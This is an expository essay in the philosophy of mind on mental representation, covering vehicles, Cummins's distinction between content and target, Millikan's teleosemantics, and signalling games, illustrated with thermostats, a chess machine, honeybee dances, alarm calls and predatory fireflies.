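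Around 1990 some researchers in cognitive science began to argue that psychology should do without representations altogether. Markman and Dietrich reply that these critics are rejecting only particular properties that people had come to think all representations must have. They list five: being enduring, being discrete, having parts that combine, being abstract and being governed by rules. A printed sentence has at least the first three. The mercury column is neither discrete nor made of parts that combine, and its height may change within an hour, but it meets all the conditions for a vehicle. So showing that a brain contains nothing like sentences does not show that it contains no vehicles.

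### Which differences count

The right-hand column of the table assumes we can already tell which of an object's physical features belong to the vehicle. The hiker's map has many features besides its lines, including its weight, its creases and a coffee stain near the river. Why are the lines part of the vehicle but not the stain?

The natural answer is that she steers by the lines and ignores the stain. On this view, the consumer's sensitivity decides which physical differences are differences between vehicles. The thermostat makes the point without a person. The furnace switch responds only to whether the strip is touching the contact. Two curvatures that both leave a gap are all the same to it, so as far as the furnace is concerned the strip provides two vehicles, one for *too cold* and one for *warm enough*. If an engineer fixes a pointer to the same strip and adds a dial, someone who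 reads the dial can use dozens of curvatures. One piece of metal then provides two different sets of vehicles, because it has two consumers. (O'Brien holds that each curvature represents a particular temperature. That seems right for the dial but too generous for the switch.)

This requires mentioning the consumer, but it doesn't break the rule against mentioning content. An engineer can bend the strip by hand and note when the furnace lights without knowing that the device has anything to do with temperature.

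A better objection concerns poor consumers. Suppose the hiker can't tell the symbol for a footpath from the symbol for a cart track. It would be odd to conclude that her map has one symbol instead of two. For a public vehicle such as a map, the relevant sensitivity is therefore that of the people equipped to read it, who may not include the person holding it. A vehicle in a brain has no such public, and it is hard to count a difference as one between vehicles if no mechanism in that brain can respond to it.

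Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that theorists need to be explicit about what they take to bear content. Connectionist networks illustrate the need, because several things in them might be vehicles. Suppose somebody trains a network to sort recordings of vowels. Each recording activates an input layer, which drives a middle or "hidden" layer, which drives the output. The vehicle could be the activity of a single unit, the exact pattern of activity across the hidden layer, or the strengths of the connections.

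Treating each exact pattern as its own type of vehicle makes the network's success hard to understand. No two recordings are quite alike, so a new recording produces a pattern that has never occurred before. Each new recording would therefore produce a new type of vehicle, and the network's past training on other vehicles would not explain why it gets the answer right.

Shea's proposal is that in some networks the vehicles are *clusters*. If the hidden layer has fifty units, each pattern is a list of fifty numbers, and one can treat it as a point in a space of fifty dimensions. After training, the points for recordings of "ah" lie close together and the points for "ee" lie close together somewhere else. Each cluster is a vehicle type, and each pattern that falls within it is a token. A new "ah" lands among the old ones, and the output layer treats it as it treated them. (Research on present-day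 networks more often looks for directions in such a space than for clusters.)

A statistician could find these clusters from the distances between points, without knowing that the recordings were of vowels. But the distances alone would not make the clusters vehicles. If the output layer responded differently to the two halves of the "ah" cluster, there would be a case for counting two vehicles there, however tightly the points were packed. So physical measurement can identify candidate vehicles before anyone knows what consumes them, and which candidates count as vehicles then depends on how the consumer responds to them. This seems true of thermostats and brains as well as networks.

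### How can what a vehicle is about make any difference?

If a radio bulletin about a rail strike wakes the hiker, it does so by being loud. Any equally loud sound would have woken her, whatever it was about. The worry is that all vehicles are like this. A brain state acts on muscles through its physical properties, so what it is about seems to make no difference to what it causes.

O'Brien calls this the *content causation problem* and derives it from three claims that many philosophers accept. The first is that mental states cause behaviour because of what they are about. The second is that the brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties, which are those it would have whatever its surroundings were. The third is that what mental states are about does not depend on the brain's intrinsic properties alone. Thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge persuaded many people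 of the third claim, and the hiker can illustrate it. If a distant planet had a town exactly like hers, and in it a woman whose brain matched hers cell for cell, each woman's memory would be about her own town. Both brains would send the same signals to the same muscles, so both women would turn left. The difference in what their memories are about would have no effect on how they move.

Koch points out that the three claims are not strictly inconsistent, since they might describe the same behaviour at two levels, one mental and one physical. They conflict only if we add that all behaviour has a sufficient physical cause and that it has no second, separate cause. Both assumptions are popular. *Content and causation* sets out the options that then remain, none of them very attractive: thoughts have no physical effects, they are identical with physical causes, or every action has two sufficient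 causes.

Dennett avoids the problem by giving up the claim that mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content. Others describe behaviour more broadly, as walking to *this* station and not just as moving one's legs, so that its causes can include relations to the town. The most popular response has been to look for a "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is in the head. Critics object that narrow content is no longer about anything, since someone who thinks of an apple is thinking of a fruit, not of a role that a state plays in her brain.

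O'Brien's own solution relies on the dispositions that he thinks make a mental vehicle about something. These dispositions are in the brain, so they can cause behaviour. To work out what relation between vehicle and object could explain them, he returns to the thermostat. Changes in room temperature *cause* changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature also *corresponds* to the temperature, degree by degree. O'Brien argues that only the correspondence explains why the thermostat can control the furnace. The furnace would still come on at the right times if the curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, but not if the temperature affected the strip without changing its shape. He concludes that content can matter if it depends on this kind of correspondence, since the shape that makes the strip correspond to the temperature also works the switch.

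Koch objects that the dispositions already solve the problem without any appeal to correspondence. Being disposed to turn left at the church means having some property that would produce a left turn if the church came into view, and that property can be intrinsic to the brain. If the relational side of content consists in such dispositions, correspondence is "only indirectly relevant".

In his reply, O'Brien says that a vehicle's power to create dispositions itself needs explaining. The *Mona Lisa* makes people think of a dark-haired woman with an enigmatic smile only because the paint looks like such a woman, and an account that left this out would be incomplete. He thinks the same is true of vehicles in the brain.

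The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who see the painting *recognise* the likeness, while nothing in a thermostat recognises that the strip corresponds to the temperature. Markman and Dietrich mention that a lighted match under a thermostat in a freezing room will make it behave as though the room were hot. The match bends the strip to the curvature it would have in a hot room, and the switch opens. So the switch responds to the curvature whether or not the curvature corresponds to the temperature of the room. The correspondence explains why the furnace usually comes on when the room is cold, and its failure explains why the furnace stays off when the match is lit.

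The same division applies to the hiker. The physical form of her memory explains why she turned left. To explain why turning left got her to the station, one also has to mention that her memory of the streets was accurate. Content therefore helps explain success and failure. This is less than O'Brien wanted, since on this account the hiker's muscles would have moved the same way whatever her memory was about.

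Koch ends with the more radical suggestion that if content depends on how vehicles are related to one another, the brain's intrinsic properties may fix the contents of its vehicles after all, at least as a group. O'Brien would then have rejected one of the claims that produced the problem rather than solved it. The hiker and her double would have memories with the same content, a certain layout of streets, and the puzzle would be how each woman's memory comes to apply to her own town.

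## The target: what a representation is aimed at

Suppose the hiker and her double on the distant planet do have memories with the same content, a certain layout of streets. If a flood carries away a bridge in the double's town while the matching bridge on Earth stays up, the double's memory is now wrong and the hiker's is still right. Their brains and the contents of their memories still match, so the difference must come from what each woman uses her memory on. This is the memory's target, and for each woman it is her own town.

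We can usually find out the target of a person's representation by asking them, but we can't ask a mechanism in the brain. Cummins's imaginary chess machine is a helpful example here because nothing in it understands anything.

### The chess machine

The machine stores a chess position as a table that lists, for each square, the piece on it or a zero if it is empty. It is playing white, with a king, a bishop and a knight against black's lone king. It should be able to win if it avoids stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

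A look-ahead routine evaluates a short series of moves, which Cummins calls M. Black's king goes into the corner, white's king steps back to leave it a square, and black's king moves to that square, producing position P2. To evaluate M, the routine needs a table of P2, but it builds a table of a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It therefore treats M as leading to a draw, and the machine rejects the white king's move.

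The table is an accurate record of P3, since it puts every piece on the square it occupies in P3. The error lies in using the table for P2. At that stage of the computation, the function of building a table is to represent the position after M, so P2 is the target, and P2 does not satisfy the table's content.

The function explains why the machine builds a table at that moment, but not why the table shows P3. To find that out, an engineer would have to trace the computation and look for the fault.

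As with the hiker's wrong sheet, the mistake is possible only because the target and the content are fixed independently. If the content fixed the target, the machine would have been aiming at P3 all along, and if the target fixed the content, the machine would have made a table of P2 wherever it put the pieces.

In *More about Error* and the chapter that follows it, Cummins argues from the requirement that content be independent of target against "use theories", which identify a vehicle's content with whatever the system applies it to when it uses it correctly. But the chess machine example alone rules out only theories on which the target of a particular use fixes the content of that same use. A use theory could instead let certain past uses fix the content of a type of table, and let the present stage of the computation fix the present target, so that the two could differ. Such a theory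 would still face the serious problem of identifying which past uses were correct without presupposing the content.

### Intenders

Cummins uses the term *intender* for a mechanism whose function is to represent a given thing. An intender need not form any intentions. A simple visual system might be an intender for the layout of an animal's surroundings, containing smaller intenders for corners and edges.

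Suppose a chess program has a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. Whenever the program needs the locations of the pieces, it reads the table stored in this variable and uses it to choose a move. Storing a table there amounts to aiming the table at the current position. If a fault leaves the last move's table in the variable, the program will still use it, and will probably play badly.

The intender and the world both contribute to the target. The program's design makes the current position the target, and the actual board determines which position that is. When the opponent moves a piece, the target changes even if nothing inside the machine does. Likewise, the hiker and her double have the same mechanisms with the same functions, but their targets differ because they are standing in different towns.

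The same vehicle can be correct in one intender and an error in another. Cummins imagines one of Pavlov's dogs, trained to expect food when it hears a bell. The bell produces a representation of food, which is correct in an intender whose function is to represent what is coming next, but an error in one whose function is to represent the present sound.

For this reason, Cummins assigns content to types and targets to tokens. Every table of the same type represents P3, but one token may be aimed at the position after M and another at the current position, depending on the mechanism that made it. (The "You are here" stickers complicate the claim about types, since their content varies from token to token. Cummins allows for such cases in a footnote.)

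A representation can't fix its own target by naming it. The wrong sheet in the hiker's rucksack probably has the name of the next town printed across the top, but that name is part of the sheet's content, and she can still use the sheet for this town. If the printed name fixed the target, nobody could follow the wrong map.

A system with a limited number of intenders can still have an unlimited number of targets. M could itself be a variable that holds a representation of whatever series of moves the machine is considering. The target of a table in POSITION_AFTER_M then depends on what M holds. The content of one representation can therefore help to fix the target of another. This is compatible with independence, since the table of the board still does not help to fix its own target.

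### What using a vehicle on a target adds

By itself, the table of P3 is neither true nor false, much as a drawing of a cat with no caption is neither true nor false. When an intender produces the table, Cummins calls the result an *application* of the table to a target. An application does have a content that can be true or false, namely that the target is as the representation has it. He writes this as a formula:

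Application content = *f*(represented content, target)

Here *f* is whatever rule combines the two. Changing the target changes the result even if the vehicle stays the same, and different combinations can produce the same result.

| What the mechanism is for | What it produces | Content of the application |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the position after M | A table of P3 | The position after M is P3 |
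| Representing the current position | A table of P3 | The current position is P3 |
| Representing what is in the basket | A representation of the cat | The cat is in the basket |
| Representing where the cat is | A representation of the basket | The cat is in the basket |

The two cat cases differ in what would count as a mistake. Even a perfect representation of the cat would be an error in the mechanism for representing the cat's location, because a cat is not a location.

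For Cummins, a belief is an application that the system has given a certain role, such as being available for inference and open to correction. The machine believes that the position after M is P3, but it contains only a table in a particular variable, not a sentence with that content. A scientist who knows what someone believes therefore can't infer that any vehicle in the person's brain has that whole belief as its content.

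### True, but the wrong answer

A representation can be true and still be in error, because it can miss its target. Cummins gives the example of a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same holds for pronounceable non-words such as "blick". The student remembers only the fact about words. An exam then asks which of several statements best describes the effect, and the options include the statement about words and a wider one that covers non-words too. The student picks the narrower statement, which is true but is the wrong answer, because the target was the best description of the effect and not just any truth about letters.

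A representation can also be false without being in error. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician begins by supposing that there is one. The supposition is false, but the proof requires it, and a true statement in its place would be a mistake. Desires can also be false in content without being in error, since people mostly want things that are not yet the case. Cummins uses "correctness" for hitting the target, because truth is not the opposite of error.

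Correctness comes in degrees, which Cummins calls degrees of *accuracy*. The hiker's map, with one footbridge missing, is a more accurate map of the town than a sketch on the back of an envelope. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and its target, unlike truth, which relates a representation to the facts.

Some errors, which Cummins calls *forced errors*, are unavoidable because the system has no vehicle with the right content. Some maps of countries need four colours if neighbours are to differ, so a cartographer with only three will get some borders wrong. People seem unable to see a human nose as hollow, even when looking into the back of a mask. By contrast, a zoologist who knows all about voles makes an unforced error if she mistakes one for a mouse, because she could have represented the animal correctly. Forced errors support the independence requirement. A system can have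 a target that it is unable to represent correctly, so the contents available to it can't be what determines its targets.

### Two answers to "What does it represent?"

If someone asks what the machine's table represents, "P3" is a good answer if the question is about the table, and "the position after M" is a good answer if it is about what the machine is doing. Cummins therefore says that a representation *means* its content, while a use of a representation *intends* its target. On this usage, intentionality belongs to the relation between a use and its target rather than to the representation's content.

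Other authors call both the target and the content "what is represented". Weber, writing about Wittgenstein's view of pictures, noticed that "represents", "about" and "of" are all ambiguous in this way, and chose the same two words as Cummins, "target" for what a picture is supposed to be of and "content" for how the picture represents it. Cummins is not quite consistent in his use of "about", since he writes that the application of the table is about its target, but also that the table is about P3. In the schema "V is about T for C", what V is about is its target.

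The target also differs from the referent. Someone looking in a mirror who needs to represent her left hand may produce a representation that refers to her right hand. If the target were whatever the representation refers to, a representation could never refer to the wrong thing.

### Daggers, houses and Santa Claus

Chisholm argued that aboutness can't be a physical relation because we can think about things that don't exist. The chess machine has a target of this kind. P2 never occurs in the game, because the machine rejects the move that might have led to it. P2 is still a definite target, since M and the rules of chess determine where each piece would stand.

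Macbeth seems to see a dagger in the air, though no dagger is there. If the function of his visual system is to represent the layout of his surroundings, its target is the real space in front of him, and the dagger is part of the representation's content. His experience is then an ordinary misrepresentation, like mistaking a newspaper for a cat, and we can explain it without positing a special kind of object for him to see.

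An architect's drawing of a house has different targets at different stages. At first its target is the house the clients commissioned, so if they asked for three bedrooms and the architect draws two, the drawing misrepresents that house. Once the clients approve the drawing, the builders work from it and its target becomes the building plot. If they then put the door on the wrong side, the fault is theirs, as it was for the customer with the shopping list. The developer's plan of a suburb that nobody built also had a real target, a field. The field never came to satisfy the plan, but the plan was an instruction, so it was unfulfilled rather than mistaken.

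The target of Billy's thoughts about Santa Claus is harder to identify. Nothing like the rules of chess settles what Santa looks like, and no part of the world is an obvious target. One approach is to extend the idea of an intender. Cummins describes a variable whose values a system treats as properties of Socrates, though he doubts that people have any such mechanism built in. Billy might have a similar variable whose function is to hold the properties of the man who brings the presents. It could have this function even though no such man exists, just as a burglar alarm is for detecting burglars even in a house that never has any.

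The comparison with the alarm is imperfect because alarms have caught burglars elsewhere, whereas nobody has ever benefited from getting Santa's properties right. So it is unclear how a mechanism could have acquired that function, or what would make it a mechanism for Santa and not for Pegasus. A defender could say that the function is more general, such as representing whoever a piece of talk is about, and that talk about Santa and talk about Pegasus have separate histories, though neither leads back to anyone. That may be right, but it makes Billy's target depend on the language of the people around him. On Young's (2012) related view, a belief about something nonexistent can't be a relation to an external object, but it can still function as a belief by serving as a basis for action.

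Some philosophers accept special *intentional objects* instead. Their motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if the ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus, it seems to follow that they worshipped something. Alexius Meinong held that there is such an object, with all the properties people attribute to Zeus except existence. Bertrand Russell objected that this view also implies that there are golden mountains and round squares. In more careful later versions, Terence Parsons treats existence as a special kind of property that some objects lack, while Edward Zalta says that Zeus is an abstract object that does exist. Zalta's Zeus "encodes" the property of throwing thunderbolts rather than having it as a person might, roughly as a job description includes a qualification without holding it.

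Most philosophers resist these objects because they seem extravagant and because the natural sciences describe a world of concrete things in space and time. The objects also create a problem for the three-part analysis. If Billy's target were an object with exactly the properties he attributes to it, he could not be wrong about it, because target and content would always match. This is one reason a target in Cummins's sense differs from an ordinary intentional object. A believer in intentional objects could reply that Santa's properties come from the legend, so Billy is mistaken if he thinks Santa is thin. That makes error possible again, but positing the object still doesn't explain what connects Billy's thought to Santa rather than to Pegasus.

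Another view, which Brentano came close to, is that aboutness is not a relation, so a thought of Santa needs no object. This is attractive as an account of content but works less well for error, because the hiker's map can be wrong about the town only if it stands in some relation to the town.

It may be best to combine this view with the appeal to function. Content need not be a relation to anything that exists. Using a vehicle *on* something is a relation if that thing exists, but if it doesn't, the system has a mechanism with a function and nothing that fits that function. This explains P2 and the dagger well, but not yet Santa, because the function itself still needs explaining there.

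### Representations without a separate target

On Cummins's view, a map in a closed drawer has content but no target, because only uses have targets. The amended schema also includes people who are equipped to use the map, but even they may not have decided what to use it on.

In some uses, it is also hard to find a target distinct from the content. When a novelist draws an imaginary island to amuse himself, nothing he draws can be wrong, because the island has whatever coastline he gives it. One can say that the drawing has no target, or that it creates a target which it automatically fits. If he then writes a novel set on the island and an illustrator draws a new map for it, she can put the harbour on the wrong coast. Her target is the island as the novel describes it, which was fixed before she drew her map.

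In simple detectors, nearly all of the message comes from the target. A car's oil warning light and its open-door light are each either on or off. A driver who didn't know which mechanism each light belonged to would learn only "yes" or "no" from it. The distinction between target and content still applies here, but the content is too thin to explain much.

So not every representation has a target distinct from its content. What seems true is that every *use that can be mistaken* has one.

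### What an account of targets still owes

Cummins considers two accounts of what fixes a target. On the first, the target is what the system needs to represent to succeed. On the second, it is what the system "expects" to find when it looks up the representation, and this expectation is an assumption built into the system's design. He introduces the chess machine by talking about what it needs, but he adopts the second account.

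His reason is that success depends on too many other things. Suppose the rejected move would have led to a draw much later, beyond the reach of the look-ahead routine, and the move the machine plays instead wins the game. Building a table of P3 has then led to success. If the target were whatever it would benefit the machine to represent, the table would be correct, even though the routine got the position after M wrong.

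An animal can also do better by making more mistakes. A field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks, but never hawks for crows, may survive longer than one with a slower and more accurate visual system. The first mouse still makes an error each time it runs from a crow, and it wastes time and energy.

The second account also has problems. In a program, the design assumption comes from a programmer who had the current position in mind, so the target depends on someone's thoughts. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, remarks that "intended" is a metaphor here. Cummins plans to replace it with a function that a mechanism has because of natural selection. Such functions may be hard to state precisely enough. Running from a crow is an error if the mouse's mechanism is for representing hawks, but it might be correct if the mechanism is for representing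 possible danger overhead.

Evolution did not provide a mechanism for representing the best answer to an examination question. Cummins suggests that people assemble such targets as they go along, perhaps by combining simpler ones, as the chess machine does with M. He admits that nobody knows which intenders humans start with. He also holds that belief and desire differ only in what the system does with an application, and that this difference plays no part in fixing the application's target. Millikan says he never justifies separating an application's use from its target in this way.

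Cummins's account of what determines the target also contains a tension. He says that the mechanism that makes a representation determines its target, but the expectation belongs to whatever looks the representation up. Suppose a programmer reuses an old chess program to print diagrams of a famous game and leaves the variable's name unchanged. The tables in CURRENT_POSITION are now aimed at positions in the famous game. Their target changed because the rest of the program now uses them differently.

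## The consumer: the system that uses the vehicle

The reused chess program suggests that what a vehicle is aimed at depends on the system that uses it. Ruth Millikan had already built a theory of representation around users in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and gave a shorter version in the paper "Biosemantics" (1989).

One of her favourite examples is the waggle dance of the honeybee. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and waggles in a straight run across the upright comb. Other bees follow the dance and fly out to the nectar. If the run points straight up, the nectar lies in the direction of the sun. If it points 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the nectar lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The farther away the nectar is, the longer the run. The bees need not understand any of this, so they are a better test case than the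 hiker for a theory that can't presuppose thought.

### What a thing is for

The theory starts from the idea of a *proper function*, which Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes as what a type of thing has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants, so pumping is the heart's proper function.

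A thing can therefore have a function it fails to perform, as a damaged heart does, or even one that things of its type seldom perform. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but animals still blink because of the times it works.

New things can have functions too, if the mechanism that makes them works by a rule. A chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of matching the animal's skin to the background. On a background that no chameleon has sat on before, the resulting pattern may be new, but it still has the function of hiding the animal. Perhaps no bee has ever danced for nectar at exactly 37 degrees and 1,310 metres, but such a dance would also have a function because of the mechanism that produced it.

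### From past success to content

Using the bees, one can set out Millikan's account of content in five steps:

1. A producer, the mechanism in the forager that makes the dance, and a consumer, the mechanism in a follower that turns a dance into a flight, have evolved to work together.
2. The consumer has a proper function, which is to get bees to nectar.
3. On some past occasions, consumers of this kind performed that function, and their doing so explains why bees still have them.
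4. An explanation of those successes has to mention that the nectar lay in the place that corresponded to the dance, by the rule about the sun and the length of the run.
5. The content of a new dance is the condition that the same rule assigns to it.

The conditions in the fourth step are those that held when the consumer did its job in the way that kept it in existence. Millikan calls them *Normal*, with a capital N, because they need not be usual.

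Suppose the sun is at a bearing of 150 degrees, and a forager's run points 40 degrees to the right of vertical. By the rule, the content of the dance is that there is nectar at a bearing of 190 degrees. If another bee makes the same run later in the day, when the sun has reached 180 degrees, the content is that there is nectar at 220 degrees. The vehicle therefore includes the time and place of the dance as well as the movement.

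If a farmer mows the meadow at 190 degrees after the forager leaves it, the followers will fly there and find nothing. Their flight mechanisms work as they should, but the condition those mechanisms depend on doesn't hold, so the dance misrepresents.

Many other conditions contributed to past successes, including air to fly in and a steady force of gravity. It would be odd if every dance were also about the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that several of Millikan's interpreters favour, which is to count only conditions specific to the vehicle. There is air whether or not anyone dances, and whichever way she points, whereas the place of the nectar has to vary with the dance. (Philosophers still dispute how specific the resulting contents are, for instance whether a signal in a frog's brain is about flies or about food.)

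The third step explains how a theory based on use can pick out the correct past uses without presupposing the content, a problem that Cummins's argument raised. Millikan picks them out by their results. A biologist could identify the flights that fed a colony without any view of what the dances meant. The content of a present dance can also differ from the facts, because past successes settle the rule, while the dance's target, where the nectar is now, depends on the countryside around the hive.

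History also helps explain "behaviour towards T" without relying on aboutness, which the phrase threatened to bring back into O'Brien's theory of dispositions. A follower's flight is directed towards nectar, even if it ends at a mown meadow, because flights of this kind have persisted as a result of ending at nectar. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, stops the regress of interpreters much as O'Brien does, by treating interpretation as acting in a way that suits a condition.

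The producer and consumer can also be inside one animal. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* describes red-backed salamanders, which forage less when the water around them carries an odour typical of the snakes that eat them. A mechanism sensitive to the odour produces an internal signal, and another mechanism responds by reducing foraging. Foraging less has helped salamanders only when a predator was near, since otherwise they missed meals, so the signal's content is roughly that there is a predator around.

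A consumer may itself produce vehicles for a further consumer. In Papineau's example, one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses its output to build representations of whole objects. The bees may have such a chain too. Millikan cites evidence that a dance first leads a follower to mark the nectar's location on a mental map, and that she then uses the map to fly there.

### Describing and directing at once

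When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving is useful only if there is danger at that place and time, and the slap is supposed to make the other beavers dive. On Millikan's view, the slap is therefore both a description with the content *danger here now* and an instruction with the content *dive*.

She calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. A representation is *directive* if it has the function of guiding its user to bring about the condition it specifies, as a blueprint does. It is *descriptive* if that condition must already hold for the user's response to succeed as designed. The bee dance is both directive and descriptive.

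Millikan argues that the double form comes before the pure forms and is not a combination of them. A pure description, such as a belief that there is food by the fence, leads to action only when the animal combines it with a desire to eat and draws a conclusion from the two. Chicks need no such inference to respond to a hen's food call. They hear it and run to the place it comes from.

Artiga objects that the test for directive content is too broad. In Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer that is supposed to do something in response to it. If that is enough to make a representation an instruction, then all representations are instructions, including beliefs.

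Millikan's own example of a belief suggests a reply. Someone who believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may go and fetch it, or may infer that Susan has returned it. Which she does depends on what she wants and what else she believes, so the belief isn't tied to a particular action as the slap is tied to diving. That seems a real difference, but it is a matter of degree, and the theory doesn't specify how many uses a signal can have before it stops counting as an instruction.

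### A call that nobody hears

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Papineau, citing a 1980 field study, reports that they run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. He thinks these responses determine what the calls mean. If looking up is what helps against eagles, then the call that makes them look up means *eagle*, even if low-flying aeroplanes often prompt it.

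Suppose that a vervet gives the eagle call when the rest of the troop is out of earshot. Nothing uses the call, so on a strict reading of the three-place schema it is not about anything. Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation* explains why teleosemantic theories like Millikan's, which base content on functions, avoid this result. They require consumers for the type of signal, not for every token. Listeners have responded to eagle calls often enough, and with enough benefit, to give the calling mechanism its function. This call came from that mechanism, so it is about an eagle whether or not anyone hears it.

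This also explains what makes a consumer *equipped* to use a vehicle, as readers of English are equipped to use the unread book about the Crimean War. On Millikan's theory, the consumer must have the function of responding to vehicles of that type, and the pebbles on the beach have no such consumer.

### A game with two signals

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that reduces producers and consumers to their simplest form. A sender observes which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts. Each act is right for a different state, and both players get a reward if the receiver performs the act that is right for the actual state.

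*Signals that make a Difference* (Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville) illustrates the game with a warning system from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the steeple if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, and Paul Revere was to ride out and spread the right warning. The opposite code would have worked equally well. If neither player randomises, each has four possible rules. Of the sixteen combinations, only two always match the act to the state. Lewis called these two *signalling systems*.

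Lewis's players choose their rules by reasoning about each other. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, shows that players can learn to signal without such reasoning. He gives the sender an urn for each state and the receiver an urn for each signal, and every urn contains balls of two colours. A fair coin determines the state. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state, and its colour determines the signal. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal, and the colour determines the act. If the act is right, each player adds another ball of the drawn colour to the urn it came from. With probability one, this process provably approaches one of the two signalling systems.

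Skyrms measures how much information a signal carries by how far it changes the probabilities of the states. Suppose that the two states are equally likely and that the sender picks the right signal 90% of the time. Before the signal, each state has a probability of 0.5. After it, one has 0.9 and the other 0.1. For each state, one divides the new probability by the old, takes the logarithm to base 2, and weights the result by the new probability. Adding the two results gives the information in bits:

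0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53

A perfectly reliable signal would carry 1 bit, and one sent at random would carry none.

This calculation doesn't include the receiver. The lanterns still carry 0.53 bits if Revere is asleep, or if he is awake and always gives the wrong warning. Calcott and colleagues illustrate this with a second channel that copies the first exactly but doesn't reach the receiver. It carries as much information as the first, and a predator might well exploit it.

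*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content. A signal's *informational content* is the probability of each state of the world once the signal has been sent. Its *functional content* depends on which states help to keep the sender's and receiver's rules in place through evolution, learning or another selection process. A signal has functional content only if such a process has made those rules stable and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal.

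In the 90% game, the informational content of the first signal is 0.9 for the first state and 0.1 for the second. Its functional content is the first state, because the receiver's response to the signal earns a reward only in that state. One signal in ten is therefore false. Informational content can't be false in this way, because it is a kind of correlational information.

Functional content is close to what Millikan means by content. Shea and colleagues consider both kinds of content useful, but only functional content can explain why people who study animal signals talk about lies and false alarms.

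### Alarms that are usually false

Once responses have costs, a signal can be worth heeding even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose that a predator is near on 5% of occasions. An alarm call follows on 95% of the occasions when there is a predator, and on 10% of those when there isn't. Over 2,000 occasions, the numbers are:

| | Occasions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Predator near | 100 | 95 |
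| No predator | 1,900 | 190 |
| Total | 2,000 | 285 |

A predator is near at only 95 of the 285 alarms, or one in three.

Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing and 100 by being captured, and that when a predator is near, it always escapes if it flees and is always captured if it stays. At an alarm, the animal loses 1 unit if it flees. If it stays, it loses 100 one time in three, or about 33 on average. An animal that flees at every alarm and only then loses 285 units by fleeing and 500 to the five predators that trigger no alarm, a total of 785. It would lose 10,000 by never fleeing and 2,000 by fleeing on every occasion. With these losses, fleeing at an alarm would be better than staying even if a predator were near at only two alarms in a hundred.

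On Millikan's theory, the alarm means that a predator is near, although there usually isn't one. The 190 times the animals fled from nothing were pure loss, so they can't explain why the habit of fleeing persists. Papineau makes the same argument about vervets, supposing for his example that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of their eagle calls. He compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

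The alarm might instead mean only that a predator is *more likely than usual*. All 285 alarms would then be true, since the probability rises from 5% to 33%. Papineau's argument counts against this weaker reading, because the benefit came entirely from the occasions when a predator was there. But the argument explains each successful flight separately. The rise in probability does help explain why the policy as a whole works better than fleeing at random, and a defender of the weaker reading could cite this.

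The formal measure that Shea and colleagues propose works poorly for this example. It counts a state towards a signal's content only if the receiver's response in that state leaves the sender and receiver both better off than they would be, on average, under the best policy that ignored signals. Here that policy is to flee every time, for a payoff of −1. Fleeing from a real predator also has a payoff of −1, so by this measure the alarm has no functional content. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not be final. Asking informally which state explains why the response was worth making gives a better answer here.

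### Must the producer and the consumer cooperate?

Millikan requires a producer and consumer that have evolved to cooperate. The usual argument is that senders would stop signalling and receivers would stop listening if they gained nothing from it. Their interests can differ, as long as each benefits often enough from what the other does.

Some signals seem to break this rule. Females of the firefly species *Photuris versicolor* imitate the flashes that females of other firefly species make when they are ready to mate, and eat the males that come. The predator's flash seems to mean *female ready to mate*, since that meaning is why it attracts males. But she and the male have nothing to gain from cooperating, and her flashing mechanism did not evolve to flash when such a female is present.

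Stegmann concludes in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009) that cooperation is unnecessary, and that consumers alone determine whether something is a signal and what it means. The male's response evolved to deal with willing females, so the flash means a willing female to him, whoever makes it. The same signal can then mean different things to different consumers. Male wolf spiders, for example, wave and tap their forelegs in courtship, and jumping spiders use the display to find wolf spiders to eat, so on Stegmann's view the display means food to a jumping spider.

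Artiga, who defends the cooperation requirement, points out two costs of dropping it. If only a consumer at the scene can make something a representation, then a courtship display that no other spider sees represents nothing. And if any suitable consumer will do, smoke becomes a representation as soon as some animal evolves to respond to it. (Critics say that even Millikan's stricter theory admits too many things.)

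He offers two ways to fit the fireflies into Millikan's theory. The predator's flash may not be a signal, and the male just mistakes it for one. Similarly, the larvae of one blister beetle cluster into a shape that attracts male bees, but nobody thinks the cluster really is a female bee. Alternatively, the predator's flash may belong to the same biological kind as the flashes it copies, and have their meaning because cooperating fireflies gave that meaning to the kind.

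The first suggestion is simpler, and the three-part analysis supports it. Whatever one says about the flash, the male's visual system produces a brain state that the mechanisms steering him use. Both systems belong to the same insect, which benefits when they cooperate. The brain state represents a willing female where there is none. This misrepresentation meets all of Millikan's conditions, and the male dies because of it. Stegmann's theory remains attractive to people who want to say that the flash itself is false.

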